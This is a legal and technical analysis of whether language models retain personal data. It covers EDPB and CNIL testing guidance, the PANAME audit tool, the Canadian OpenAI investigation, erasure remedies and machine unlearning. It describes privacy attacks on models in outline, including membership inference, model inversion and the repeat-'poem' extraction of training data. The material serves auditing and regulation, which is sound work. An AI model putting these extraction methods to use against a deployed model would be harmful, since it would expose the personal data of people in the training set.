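| Measures on outputs | Whether they make it harder to obtain personal data through queries | They may not stop someone who has the weights |
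| Engineering checks | Audits and code reviews showing that the developer built the model as planned | They examine the process, not the weights |
| Attack tests | Their scope, frequency, quantity and quality | They cover only the attacks that the developer tried |

The EDPB does not treat the presence or absence of any of these items as conclusive. A developer can also argue from theory, for instance that its training data are far too large for the model to hold. The EDPB mentions the ratio of data to parameters as possible evidence, but the book experiments showed that such averages are weak evidence about any one text.

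Of the six kinds of evidence, only attack tests examine the finished model. The developer normally runs them and has an interest in the result, so the details of the testing matter. The EDPB wants the file to record who tested the model, when, how and to what extent.

### When a model needs testing

The CNIL does not require attack tests for every model. It lists indicators that a model may have memorised personal data:

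- The training data contain precise, identifying details, such as names, faces, voices, addresses or dates of birth.
- Some records are rare or unusual.
- The data contain exact or approximate duplicates.
- The model has many parameters for the amount of training data.
- The model may be overfitted, which means that it has learned the training data too closely.
- The training algorithm offers no guarantee of confidentiality, such as differential privacy.
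- The developer fine-tuned the model on personal data.
- The model generates content similar to its training data.
- Researchers or journalists have reported successful attacks on comparable models.

A single indicator can be enough to require a test, but a model with none may still need one. The CNIL also suggests a quick check for generative models, in which the developer enters very specific prompts and sees whether any training data come out. The developer learns very little if none do, but any training data that come out, even if they are not personal, show that the model memorises.

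The CNIL's first example, a large language model trained on unmodified web data, shows so many of these signs that the list is hardly necessary. The list is more useful for small models that only make predictions. In another of the CNIL's examples, researchers train a model on patients' locations, medical histories and habits to predict lung cancer from air pollution. Some areas have few patients, so those patients' records are unusual. An attacker who already knows a lot about one of them might be able to work out from the model's scores whether that person has cancer. The CNIL considers this one indicator sufficient to require a test, even though the model doesn't generate text.

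### Running the tests

The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and moving on to harder ones. For a chatbot's model, the easiest attack is to ask it questions. Models that only classify or predict need other methods. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to try out a testing tool, explains these methods in some detail.

Membership inference can do serious harm if the training set is sensitive, such as a register of psychiatric patients. In the more advanced form of the attack, the tester trains several "shadow models" on data they control, including some records and leaving others out. The tester then trains a classifier to recognise how a model behaves on records in its training data, and applies the classifier to the real model.

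Attribute inference fills in a missing detail about a person. An attacker who knows a man's age, sex and postcode can enter them with each possible income and note which one produces the most confident prediction. This works only if the model has learned something about that man's record. Otherwise the attacker is only making an ordinary statistical guess from what similar people usually earn.

Model inversion reconstructs the training data themselves. To recover Mr Dupont's face from a model that recognises people, the attacker starts with random grey pixels and uses the model to score how likely the picture is to show him. The attacker then calculates the gradient, much as one does to adjust weights in training, to find which pixels to lighten or darken to raise the score. After many small changes, the noise may turn into a blurred but identifiable face.

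The CNIL notes that a model's resistance to one kind of attack is not evidence of resistance to another. When an attack succeeds, the developer must identify the type of personal data extracted. If the developer then stops testing, it must assume that every type of data in the training set is as easy to extract as the type it found. Otherwise, it can continue with harder attacks and estimate the likelihood of extraction for each type separately.

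The CNIL illustrates this choice with a hospital that wants a language model to help doctors write consultation reports. The hospital trains the model on public data, then fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple questions extract personal data from the public texts, but nothing from the medical reports. If the hospital stops testing here, it has to treat its patients' records as easy to extract and protect the model accordingly. If it tests further, it may find the records much harder to extract, and the law may then require less of the hospital.

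Further testing can't show that the hospital's model is anonymous, because the model has already produced personal data in response to simple questions. It can only show how strict the safeguards must be, so a developer that plans to protect the model strictly anyway can sensibly stop early. A hospital that wants to relax its safeguards has to rely on the harder attacks failing, and such failures are difficult to interpret.

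### PANAME and the tools for testing

Researchers have published many attacks, but mostly as experimental code for scientific papers. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) describes this work as hard for companies to use, because the literature is scattered, the code takes a lot of work to adapt, and there is no common standard. In June 2025 the CNIL and three partners therefore started an 18-month project to build a shared testing tool, PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models). PEReN, a French government unit for digital regulation, was to write most of the software. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributed its knowledge of attacks, and IPoP, a research project led by the computer science institute Inria, provided scientific direction.

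In early 2026 the partners invited companies, laboratories and public bodies in the EU to test the tool on their own models without pay. Testing a model for personal data can itself be processing of personal data, and the call for volunteers addressed this. The CNIL considered that the trials could count as scientific research. Participants still had to identify a lawful basis, work in a secure environment and restrict access to the results, which they could not use to make decisions about individuals.

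The partners published the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026, according to Lausson's *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026). Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* reports that about thirty companies had tried it by then. The software connects to a model, prepares the test data, runs the attacks, calculates the risk and writes a report. It supports black-box and white-box tests, and works with hosted models and some common formats for models on a company's own computers. The partners plan a scientific challenge and a workshop in early 2027.

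The published accounts of the release do not give the number of volunteers' models that leaked personal data, so PANAME has not yet added to the evidence about what weights retain. It may still help authorities, because developers that use the same software are easier to compare. But each developer chooses the test data and how long to run the attacks, and poor choices could let a leaking model pass. The partners warn that a negative result cannot rule out a leak.

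Nicolas Anciaux of Inria names benchmarking and bias as current problems with membership inference on language models (Anciaux, in *LLMs and Privacy*). A tester has to compare the training texts with similar texts that were not used in training. If the second group is newer, the test may separate the groups by date and only appear to detect membership. The EDPB cites a paper titled *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*.

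*PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024) proposes generating artificial data for the comparison. The method needs only part of the training data and no retraining, so it is much more practical for large models than training several shadow models. But the artificial data must closely resemble the real data, or the same problem returns.

### What a negative test proves

Suppose a tester asks a model for personal details 10,000 times and never gets a real one. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that all of them fail is $(1-q)^{10{,}000}$. A high *q* would make so many failures very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the highest *q* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time:

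$$(1-q)^{10{,}000} \geq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

The test's 10,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.03% per try. At that rate, a million queries would produce about 300 extractions. The real rate may be zero, but the test can't establish this.

For a large number of tries *n*, the bound is approximately 3/*n*. A tester therefore needs about three million failed tries in a row to show that a million queries would produce at most one extraction on average. This is feasible for an automated test of a small model, but a popular chatbot may receive far more than a million queries a day.

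The calculation also assumes that each try is independent of the others, which is seldom true. Testers often use a limited set of prompts and repeat each one. If one attempt with a prompt fails, the next attempt with the same prompt is more likely to fail too. A common correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of tries per prompt, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results for one prompt are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). The formula gives the number of independent tries that would be equally informative.

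| How the tester made 10,000 tries | Equivalent independent tries | 95% upper bound per try | Extractions in a million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10,000 | 0.03% | Up to 300 |
| 100 prompts, 100 times each, $\rho$ = 0.1 | About 920 | 0.33% | Up to 3,300 |
| 100 prompts, 100 times each, $\rho$ = 1 | 100 | 3% | Up to 30,000 |

The last row describes a model that always chooses the most probable token, so repeating a prompt produces the same answer. A report that gives only the total number of queries may therefore make a test look a hundred times larger than it was.

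Even the first row gives only an average over the tester's own prompts. The EDPB's standard is stricter because it requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every person in the training data. Suppose the training data mention ten million people, and the tester asks one question about each of 10,000 people picked at random. Even if one question always revealed a retained detail, a test that found none could still miss about 3,000 people whose details the model could give out.

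Asking once can miss a detail the model has retained. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's Enron experiment, the first test of DeepSeek-V3.1 found 31 addresses, although the weights held at least 74. If a test finds only 42% of the retained details, the possible number of people rises from 3,000 to about 7,000. The result is almost meaningless for any particular person. If the tester asked about Anna Kowalska once and the model failed to give her number, the 95% upper confidence bound on how often it would give the number is 95%.

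To check how well a test detects personal data in a model, developers can plant invented phone numbers in the training data beforehand, some once and others many times, as Noor and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiment. If the test finds most of the planted numbers, its failure to find real ones is some evidence that the model does not contain them, but if it misses the planted numbers too, the test may be too weak. An authority could reasonably ask for this check, although developers cannot apply it to models they have already trained.

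Differential privacy is another partial answer because it protects against any attack someone might use. But the protection weakens for a person whose details appear in many passages.

### Stronger attacks and later leaks

The statistics above also apply to only one method of attack. Lausson recalls that in 2023 Nasr and colleagues made ChatGPT output training data by asking it only to repeat the word "poem". A tester who had spent the previous year asking ordinary questions would probably never have tried this, and asking ten times as many would not have helped. The EDPB accordingly tells authorities that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

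This is why the CNIL asks developers to recheck their analysis regularly. It also recommends giving users a way to report leaks, such as a button in the chatbot or a contact form. If a user reports that a supposedly anonymous model has given out Anna's phone number, the developer has to prevent further exploitation and find out, if possible, whether anyone has already used the weakness and who. It also has to consider whether it must notify the CNIL of a data breach, and it must inform Anna if the risk to her is high. In a serious case, the CNIL may require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

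The duty to recheck is harder to fulfil for open-weight models, because other developers modify them and publish the results. If someone extracts Anna's number from one model, models derived from it may also contain the number. The CNIL has built a tool called Genmod that traces which models derive from which, and released an improved version on 26 August 2026 (CNIL, *AI*, 2026). This gives testers a list of models to check, but doesn't show which ones have kept the number.

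### What access to the weights adds

White-box access, meaning access to a model's weights, removes some of the uncertainty of testing by queries. Suppose a model given the words "Anna Kowalska's phone number is" has a one in ten million chance of continuing with her real number. A tester who can only query the model would need about 30 million tries for a 95% chance of seeing the number at least once. A tester who has the weights and already knows the number can calculate its probability in a single pass.

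To check whether that probability is suspicious, the tester can, for example, calculate the same probability for 9,999 invented numbers with the same area code and format. If the model has learned nothing about Anna's number, the real one has a one in 10,000 chance of ranking as the most probable. If it does rank first, the weights very probably retain some information about it, even though ordinary users are unlikely to obtain the number.

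This could prove more than the law requires. The EDPB's test is whether someone can obtain the number by reasonable means, and a faint statistical trace may not be enough. However, someone with the weights can use a program to search for the most probable continuations instead of waiting for the model to produce the number by chance. If Anna's number is near the top of the list, finding it may be quite easy. The EDPB explicitly includes cases in which someone deduces personal data from the model itself with little or no querying.

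A tester with the weights can also train the model further, the method that brought out the additional Enron addresses, or use the gradients for model inversion. The PANAME partners asked volunteers whether they could give the software access to internal values such as the model's error and last-layer gradients. These values make attacks stronger, but a tester cannot tell from them how the model represents a person.

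Interpretability researchers have tried to find where a model retrieves facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave a model sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle". They recorded the activations, then disturbed the numbers that represented "Space Needle" until the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring certain activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, often brought the answer back. This suggests that the model retrieves facts about a subject at fairly specific points.

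The method's drawback for an audit is that it starts with a fact the model already gives in reply to a known prompt. It can explain how the model recalls Anna's birthplace, but it can't find a phone number that nobody has thought to ask about.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) came closer to a search tool in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many simpler components. Some components were active when the model read the name of an athlete, film, city or song it knew, and others when it read a name it did not know. The components affect the model's answers, since strengthening the first kind could make a chat model invent details about unfamiliar names it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

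An auditor could use such components to screen a long list of names and question the model at length only about those it seems to recognise. This would take far fewer questions than testing everyone at length. But the model might recognise "Anna Kowalska" because it is a common Polish name, without having retained the phone number of the woman who complained or anything else about her. The screen could also miss a number the model has retained, since the model may link it to the text of an old business website and not to its owner's name. Nazare and colleagues' results suggest that context can work this way.

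Auditors could also train a small program, called a probe, to read a fact such as someone's year of birth from the activations. They must then check that the probe has not learned the answers itself, for instance by testing it on people who were not in the probe's training data. Even a successful probe finds only the type of fact that the auditors chose to look for.

These methods can currently support a finding that a model has retained something about a person, but they can't show that it has retained nothing, because none of them produces a complete list of what the weights hold. They could still become important for the legal test, because the EDPB tells authorities to consider technological developments when deciding which means are reasonably likely to be used. If reading facts from weights becomes cheap and reliable, a model that counted as anonymous could lose that status even if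 its weights haven't changed.

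## What a person can have erased from a trained model

If a test shows that a chatbot's model can give out Anna Kowalska's phone number, she will probably want the developer to delete it. The fullest official account of what she could get is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), in which four Canadian privacy offices examine access, correction and deletion separately. The offices concluded that OpenAI had failed on all three with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they disagreed about how far its later measures solved the problems. None of them ordered OpenAI to remove anyone's information from a model's weights.

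### Access to the training data

Anna can't ask for much until she knows what OpenAI holds about her. If she has a ChatGPT account, she can download her conversations, although the offices found some of the files too technical for most people to read. Information from the training data is much harder to get, because OpenAI gives it to her only if it can verify that the information is hers, mainly through an email address or phone number. If she has only a common name, OpenAI will tell her only whether the name appears in the data.

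OpenAI gave three reasons. First, the data have no index, so its engineers must adapt a search by hand. Second, the search takes a lot of computing power. Third, the text next to a match may be about someone else, so sending it to Anna could violate that person's privacy. The third reason is the strongest, because OpenAI shouldn't send a page about one Anna Kowalska's illness to another woman with the same name. The offices accepted that the difficulties were real. But OpenAI had collected vast amounts of personal information, some of it sensitive, without strong safeguards, and the offices found that it wasn't doing enough to meet its obligations.

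### Correcting a false answer

If Anna reports a false statement, she has to explain what is wrong and provide details such as links to the chats. OpenAI checks that the information relates to her and that ChatGPT produces it. OpenAI may then try to fine-tune the model. If that doesn't work, it adds a verified identifier, such as her name, to its blocklist. Filters then stop ChatGPT from answering questions about that identifier or including it in answers.

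The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners accepted that OpenAI may find it almost impossible to guarantee that a false statement will never reappear. In such cases, they wrote, blocking "might indeed be the only viable alternative to correction". Blocking is crude, since users get no answer instead of the right one.

OpenAI has since added two more precise tools. It can block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest available, and it uses web search for some correction requests. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5-Thinking's error rate when writing biographies of notable people was 3.7% without web search and 1.0% with it. The benefit may be smaller for Anna, because there are probably few reliable pages about her, and a search can't correct a false statement that comes from one of those pages.

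### OpenAI's case against removing data from the weights

Most Canadian privacy statutes don't contain an explicit right to deletion. The offices instead relied on people's right to withdraw consent and on the rule that organisations can keep personal information only as long as they need it for its original purpose. An organisation that has neither consent nor another legal basis should therefore delete the information.

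OpenAI replied that it can't do this with a trained model. Each change to the weights during training depends on all the earlier changes, so nobody can isolate the influence of one page afterwards. OpenAI also keeps no record of which data changed which weights.

This is a good reason to believe that OpenAI can't undo a model's training on a single page. But it doesn't rule out changing what the model produces about a person, and OpenAI says it may fine-tune a model to correct a false answer. Whether such changes remove the information or only hide it is a question for research on unlearning. OpenAI's other argument, that its models store no copies, is weaker, because a model can reproduce text without storing a copy of it.

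The offices had recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models so that they would no longer use information collected without consent from people in Canada, or show why this was impossible. The federal office accepted the technical limits and instead assessed OpenAI's other measures: the blocklist, the filtering and masking of future training data, and training its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information.

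OpenAI may reject a deletion request from a public figure. It decides who counts as a public figure by their internet presence, generally a Wikipedia page, and tends to keep information that is part of their public persona. The offices didn't get enough evidence to judge whether this process works well.

The federal office concluded that people now have an adequate way to request deletion of information in "the outputs and training datasets of models". This wording leaves out the weights, although that part of the findings is headed "Removal of personal information from OpenAI's models". The office accepted a remedy that controls ChatGPT's outputs and the data OpenAI uses to train its next model. It also relied on OpenAI's decision to retire the two older models and train its current ones fully with the new measures. Full training matters because a model built from older weights could inherit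 what those weights had retained.

### People whom OpenAI can't match to the data

OpenAI won't correct or block information that it can't match to the person asking. The offices found that matching will often be impossible, and OpenAI gave them no figures on how many requests it can match. They considered this limit on correction and blocking particularly problematic because OpenAI had collected the information without a lawful basis.

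Anna's phone number is an easy case because she can prove that it is hers, and a filter can block those digits without affecting anyone else. A claim that "Anna Kowalska, a plumber from Gdańsk, went bankrupt" is much harder. Blocking her name would also stop ChatGPT from answering questions about every other Anna Kowalska, so OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to block a name merely because someone asks. But the plumber's neighbours would know whom the answer meant, and she would have no remedy.

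A filter that blocked only the combination of her name, trade and bankruptcy might solve this. OpenAI's tool for blocking single details could probably do something similar, but the offices describe it only in connection with public figures. A private person with a common name may therefore be unable to get anything blocked, even though a politician can have a single false detail blocked.

The federal office regarded the remaining risk as limited, at least for access requests. It reasoned that if OpenAI can't uniquely associate information with someone, the information may not be that person's personal information. This is convincing for a stray first name in a list, but not for the bankrupt plumber, whom people in Gdańsk can identify even if OpenAI can't. In a footnote to the same findings, also published as the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation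 Report PIPA2026 IR 01* (2026), the offices point out that Quebec's test is stricter, since it requires that information no longer allow anyone to be identified, directly or indirectly.

### How the four offices' conclusions differ

The offices agreed on most of the facts but applied four different statutes. "Conditionally resolved" means an office found a breach but accepted the company's changes and commitments, and will check that the company carries them out.

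| Office | Access, correction and deletion | Consent for scraped data | Retention of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | Conditionally resolved | Conditionally resolved | Conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Breach found, with no separate decision on the new measures | Unresolved | Breach found, with no separate decision on the new measures |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |

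A summary table in *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026) lists only consent as unresolved for Quebec, but retention is also unresolved in the joint findings.

The federal office found that OpenAI had no valid consent when it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but accepted that it may rely on implied consent for newer models. Masking removes much of the identifying information about private individuals, and people are now more likely to expect developers to train models on public web pages. The office acknowledged that future training data will probably still include some private individuals' information, but expects this to be a small share. Under this approach, a developer may keep using weights that retain a few people's details if it has reduced the overall risk enough. This is much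 more lenient than the EDPB's test, under which an anonymous model has to protect every person in the training data.

British Columbia and Alberta have less flexible rules. In British Columbia, an organisation can assume consent if its purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and the individual voluntarily provides the information for that purpose. Otherwise, it generally has to notify people and give them a reasonable chance to decline. Alberta's rules are similar. The people whose pages OpenAI scraped had not given it their information, and OpenAI had not notified them. The two provinces' privacy offices therefore held that changes in public expectations or safeguards could not make up for the lack of consent.

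If training was unlawful from the start, blocking Anna's number afterwards doesn't make the training lawful. The same reasoning seems to apply to any model trained this way on scraped information about people in the two provinces. But both offices declined to draw conclusions about OpenAI's newer models, and neither ordered the company to change or delete any weights. So although someone in Vancouver has a stronger finding in her favour than someone in Toronto, in practice both get the same remedy, a blocklist.

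**Quebec's commission** generally requires consent when an organisation collects information about a person from someone else. It found that OpenAI had not sufficiently documented how the people in its data had been informed or had consented. It accepted OpenAI's new measures on individual rights but did not approve them for every case. According to the footnotes in the version from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, Quebec's law has a separate procedure for disputes over individual requests, which the commission decides on their facts, so Anna could still ask the commission to decide her own request.

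The dispute about retention is about what happens to training data after use. When the investigation began, OpenAI had no schedule for deleting the raw data it had scraped. It now moves datasets it no longer needs into a restricted archive, where it keeps them as a benchmark for scientific purposes. The federal office accepted this for lawfully collected data on several conditions, including that people's rights still apply to the archive. Quebec's commission wants OpenAI to tell ChatGPT users specifically about the archive, or else destroy or anonymise the personal information in it.

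None of this directly concerns weights. But if a retired model's weights hold personal information, Quebec's rule would presumably apply to stored copies of them, since OpenAI no longer needs them to run ChatGPT. The commission didn't apply the rule to retired weights, though it may still issue orders after monitoring OpenAI's progress.

### Complaints about false statements in Europe

European authorities have not yet made a comparable decision on what OpenAI must correct or erase. The first of two complaints by noyb, filed in Austria in April 2024, was on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said it could not block it without blocking everything else about the person. The tool OpenAI later described to the Canadian offices, which blocks single details about public figures, seems to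 remove that obstacle.

noyb filed the second complaint in Norway in March 2025, after ChatGPT falsely claimed that a man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for it. The answer gave his full name and mixed the invented crime with elements of his real life. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and fine-tune the model. By then ChatGPT had started searching the web for such questions and no longer called him a murderer, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. The case has since moved to the Irish authority, which was still handling it in October 2026, according to Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

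Jansen points out that the model generated the accusation rather than reproducing an error in its training data, so there may be no stored accusation for OpenAI to erase. Removing every page about the man and retraining might not help either, because a model trained on less information about someone may be more likely to generate falsehoods about them. For generated falsehoods, changing the model's answers may be the best remedy available. A retained phone number is different, because the weights contain accurate information that the developer could in principle remove.

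Under the Hamburg authority's 2024 position, both complainants could demand only that the answers change, so a reliable blocklist would be a complete remedy.

### When the CNIL expects retraining

The CNIL takes a stricter view than Hamburg in its February 2025 guidance on individual rights. If a model is not anonymous, people can in principle exercise their rights over the model as well as the training data. The CNIL recommends that developers of generative models check for a person's data by querying the model with carefully chosen prompts, based on information the person provides. This could help some people whom OpenAI can't match to its training data. Anna, for example, could submit the prompt that produced the answer about her.

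If the developer still has the training data, the CNIL wants it to remove the person's data and retrain the model, unless this would be disproportionate. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk of disclosure against the developer's rights, particularly its freedom to run a business. A small hospital model that reveals a patient's diagnosis is a good candidate for retraining. A general-purpose model that gives out a plumber's business number probably isn't, because retraining would be extremely expensive and the number was already on her public website.

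A developer can also save up deletion requests and retrain periodically, although the GDPR normally gives it at most three months to comply. OpenAI filters data out of future training, which has a similar effect, but only once OpenAI replaces the old model. Someone who asked for deletion when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 would have waited about two years for OpenAI to retire it.

The preference for retraining conflicts to some extent with limits on how long data can be kept. A developer that destroys its training data soon after use protects people from leaks, but can no longer remove one person's data and retrain the same model on the rest.

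If retraining is disproportionate, the CNIL accepts other measures, including output filters, provided the developer can show they are effective and robust. It prefers general rules that stop a model from generating personal data, rather than a list of people who have complained. General rules protect people who don't know the model has retained anything about them, and don't require the developer to keep a list of complainants' names.

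### Whether suppression counts as erasure

The GDPR does not define erasure, and lawyers can make a serious case that suppression is enough. The best precedent is *Google Spain* (2014), in which the CJEU held that people can require a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, even if the pages stay online and other searches still find them. The Court later based this right on Article 17 of the GDPR, which covers erasure. If hiding a link from searches for a name can satisfy that article, blocking a model's answers about a person arguably can too, since the harm in both cases comes mostly from what other people can find out.

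Quebec's law supports a narrower version of this argument. According to the version of the findings published by Alberta's Information and Privacy Commissioner, the law gives people two separate rights. They can have outdated or unjustified information deleted, and they can make a company stop disseminating information that causes them serious enough harm. The finding against OpenAI on deletion cites the second right. A reliable blocklist would satisfy that right, but it's less clear that it would satisfy the first.

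The best argument against accepting suppression as erasure is that the GDPR already treats them as separate remedies. Article 18 provides for restriction of processing, under which the controller keeps the data but mostly stops using them. When processing is unlawful, the individual may choose restriction instead of erasure. If a developer could answer an erasure request by blocking the outputs, it would be making that choice for the individual. The comparison with search engines also has limits, because a search engine may have good reason to keep a page that is useful for other searches, while a developer has no similar reason to keep a private phone number it had no right to collect.

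Training a model to refuse such requests also raises practical objections. OpenAI told the Canadian offices that, in its own tests, this training was 98% effective at blocking private or sensitive information with GPT-3.5 and 100% effective with GPT-4. It provided no corroboration, and a 98% rate would still let one request in fifty through. It had no measurements for opinions or rumours about people, which can do as much harm as an address. The investigation didn't cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so the findings don't establish whether a block in ChatGPT also protects Anna in those products.

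On balance, suppression should not count as erasure when the weights have retained someone's personal data, at least on the EDPB's view of weights, because the developer is still storing the data. A blocklist does work much faster than retraining, though, and it may be all that a person can reasonably demand if the data are harmless and removal would mean rebuilding a very large model. Authorities that accept a blocklist for this reason should say that they are limiting the right to erasure because removal is expensive, and should review the decision when it becomes cheaper.

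A developer that has openly released a model's weights can't use suppression, because it can't filter the output of other people's copies. It can comply with Anna's request only by publishing a corrected model and asking everyone who has the old one to replace it.

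## Whether data can be removed from weights

OpenAI told the Canadian offices that it can't remove one person's data from a trained model. Developers who say this are mostly right about their existing models. They could retrain without the data, but this is extremely expensive for a large model, and nobody has shown that a cheaper method gives the same result. The claim is weaker for future models, because before training starts a developer can choose methods that make later removal cheaper or that limit what the weights retain.

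### Exact and approximate unlearning

Suppose a developer wants to remove the influence of a web page with Anna Kowalska's phone number. The obvious standard is the model it would have had without the page. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the passages, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. Unlearning is therefore exact if it is as likely to produce any given model as retraining without the page would be. For every set *S* of possible models:

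$$\Pr[U(A(D), F) \in S] = \Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S]$$

Here *D* is the training data, *F* is the part to forget, *A* is the training procedure and *U* is the unlearning procedure.

Approximate unlearning only has to come close to this. In certified approximate unlearning, the developer proves that neither probability is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the other plus $\delta$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers. But most unlearning methods for large neural networks come with no proof, according to *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026).

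### Retraining and sharded training

Retraining from scratch without Anna's page replaces every weight and, by definition, removes the page's influence completely. But the developer can only exclude the pages it finds. If it misses an old business directory that lists her number, the new model may learn the number from there.

Sharded training, usually called SISA, reduces the retraining needed to remove data. The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, and the system combines the models' predictions. If Anna asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained her page. The developer can reduce retraining further by feeding in each shard in slices and saving the weights after each slice, then restarting from the last copy made before her page.

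Suppose training on a million pages costs €1 million, and the developer splits the work into 20 shards at €50,000 each. To remove one page, the developer retrains only the shard that contains it, which costs €50,000 instead of €1 million. If each shard is divided into ten slices, the developer has to repeat 5.5 of them on average, which costs about €27,500.

These savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. If the requests cover *k* pages scattered at random across the 20 shards, an average of $20 \times (1 - 0.95^k)$ shards need retraining.

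| Pages to remove | Shards to retrain, on average | Cost without slices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | €50,000 |
| 5 | 4.5 | €226,000 |
| 20 | 12.8 | €642,000 |
| 100 | 19.9 | €994,000 |

A developer that collects a hundred requests before acting would save almost nothing. It could use more shards, but each model would then train on less text. With 20 shards, each model trains on only 5% of the data, and the system has to run all 20 to answer a question. This would probably make a chatbot much worse and more expensive. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues on simple one-layer image classifiers, SISA was only 4 to 14 times faster than retraining.

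A developer also has to choose sharded training long before anyone complains, because it can't apply SISA to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example of such a model.

Exact deletion can take little computation for simpler models, but language models have no equivalent shortcut. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers whose weights depend on the training data only through certain sums. To delete an image, they subtracted its share of the sums and solved for the weights again. The result matched retraining in all 2,400 requests they tried. But the version that guaranteed exact deletion from every weight classified only 49% of images correctly on a standard test. A version built on an existing network reached 98%, but its guarantee didn't cover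 the data used to train that network.

Even a perfect deletion can reveal who asked for it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared models from before and after a deletion, they could identify the deleted records with a score of 0.89 to 0.98, where guessing would score 0.5. They used small models that had learned their training data too closely, so the risk may be lower for a large language model. The risk is still a concern for openly released weights, because old copies keep circulating and anyone can compare them with the corrected version.

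### Gradient-based forgetting and editing

Gradient-based methods start with the trained model and the passages to forget. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the ordinary training step:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Each step makes the model less likely to produce Anna's number after the text that preceded it, but also damages the model's other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a benchmark on which gradient ascent alone destroyed nearly all of a model's usefulness. The loss was 18% when the method also penalised changes to the model's behaviour on a sample of text to retain. Most methods therefore try both to remove the targeted data and to preserve the model's other behaviour.

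Gradient ascent is attractive because it takes little compute. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card, and the forgetting levelled off after about eight minutes.

Editing methods need only a fact and its replacement, so they work even if the developer has destroyed its training data. They change the weights in a few layers where the model seems to retrieve the fact. This takes little compute, but the edit may work for only some wordings of a prompt, as Nolte and colleagues found when they changed the president's name.

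A deleted fact may also be recoverable from facts that remain in the model. For example, the identity of Anna's brother can be inferred from who her mother is and who her mother's children are. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested four unlearning methods on 55 facts about family relationships like these. No method scored 0.8 or higher on both removing everything that implied the target fact and keeping the remaining facts accurate.

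Unlearning also faces a theoretical obstacle. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that when a method uses only gradients from the data to be forgotten, the outcome depends on the order of the model's training stages. A method that ignores this order therefore can't match retraining without that data in every case. Chatbot developers normally train in stages, so this limit applies to their models.

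### How researchers measure forgetting

Two benchmarks have dominated research on removing personal data and copyrighted text from models. TOFU uses 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then apply a method meant to remove some of the authors. They compare the probability the model assigns to the true answers with that of a model never trained on those authors. MUSE uses news articles and the *Harry Potter* books. It measures verbatim and factual recall, whether membership inference can detect that the removed text was in the training data, and how useful the model remains. It also tests how well a method works when removal requests are larger or repeated.

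Both benchmarks can make forgetting look better than it is. TOFU reuses questions from training, which *OpenUnlearning* (2025) warns may inflate the scores. *K-Bench* (2026) criticises both for treating unlearning as successful once a single output channel stops leaking the information. The benchmarks also test information that a model learned in fine-tuning, whereas a chatbot would normally have learned Anna's number in pre-training. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) found signs that tests on fine-tuned information overestimate how robust the forgetting is.

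Better questions would not fully solve this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for any model, someone could build another with exactly the same outputs whose inner layers still contain everything the original model learned. For example, if an engineer deletes an image classifier's output for "cat", it can no longer answer "cat", but its inner layers can still tell cats from dogs. A tester with only black-box access therefore can't establish that data are gone.

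### Whether forgotten content returns

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about other facts that couldn't be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Since the fine-tuning data didn't contain the answers, most of the information must still have been in the weights.

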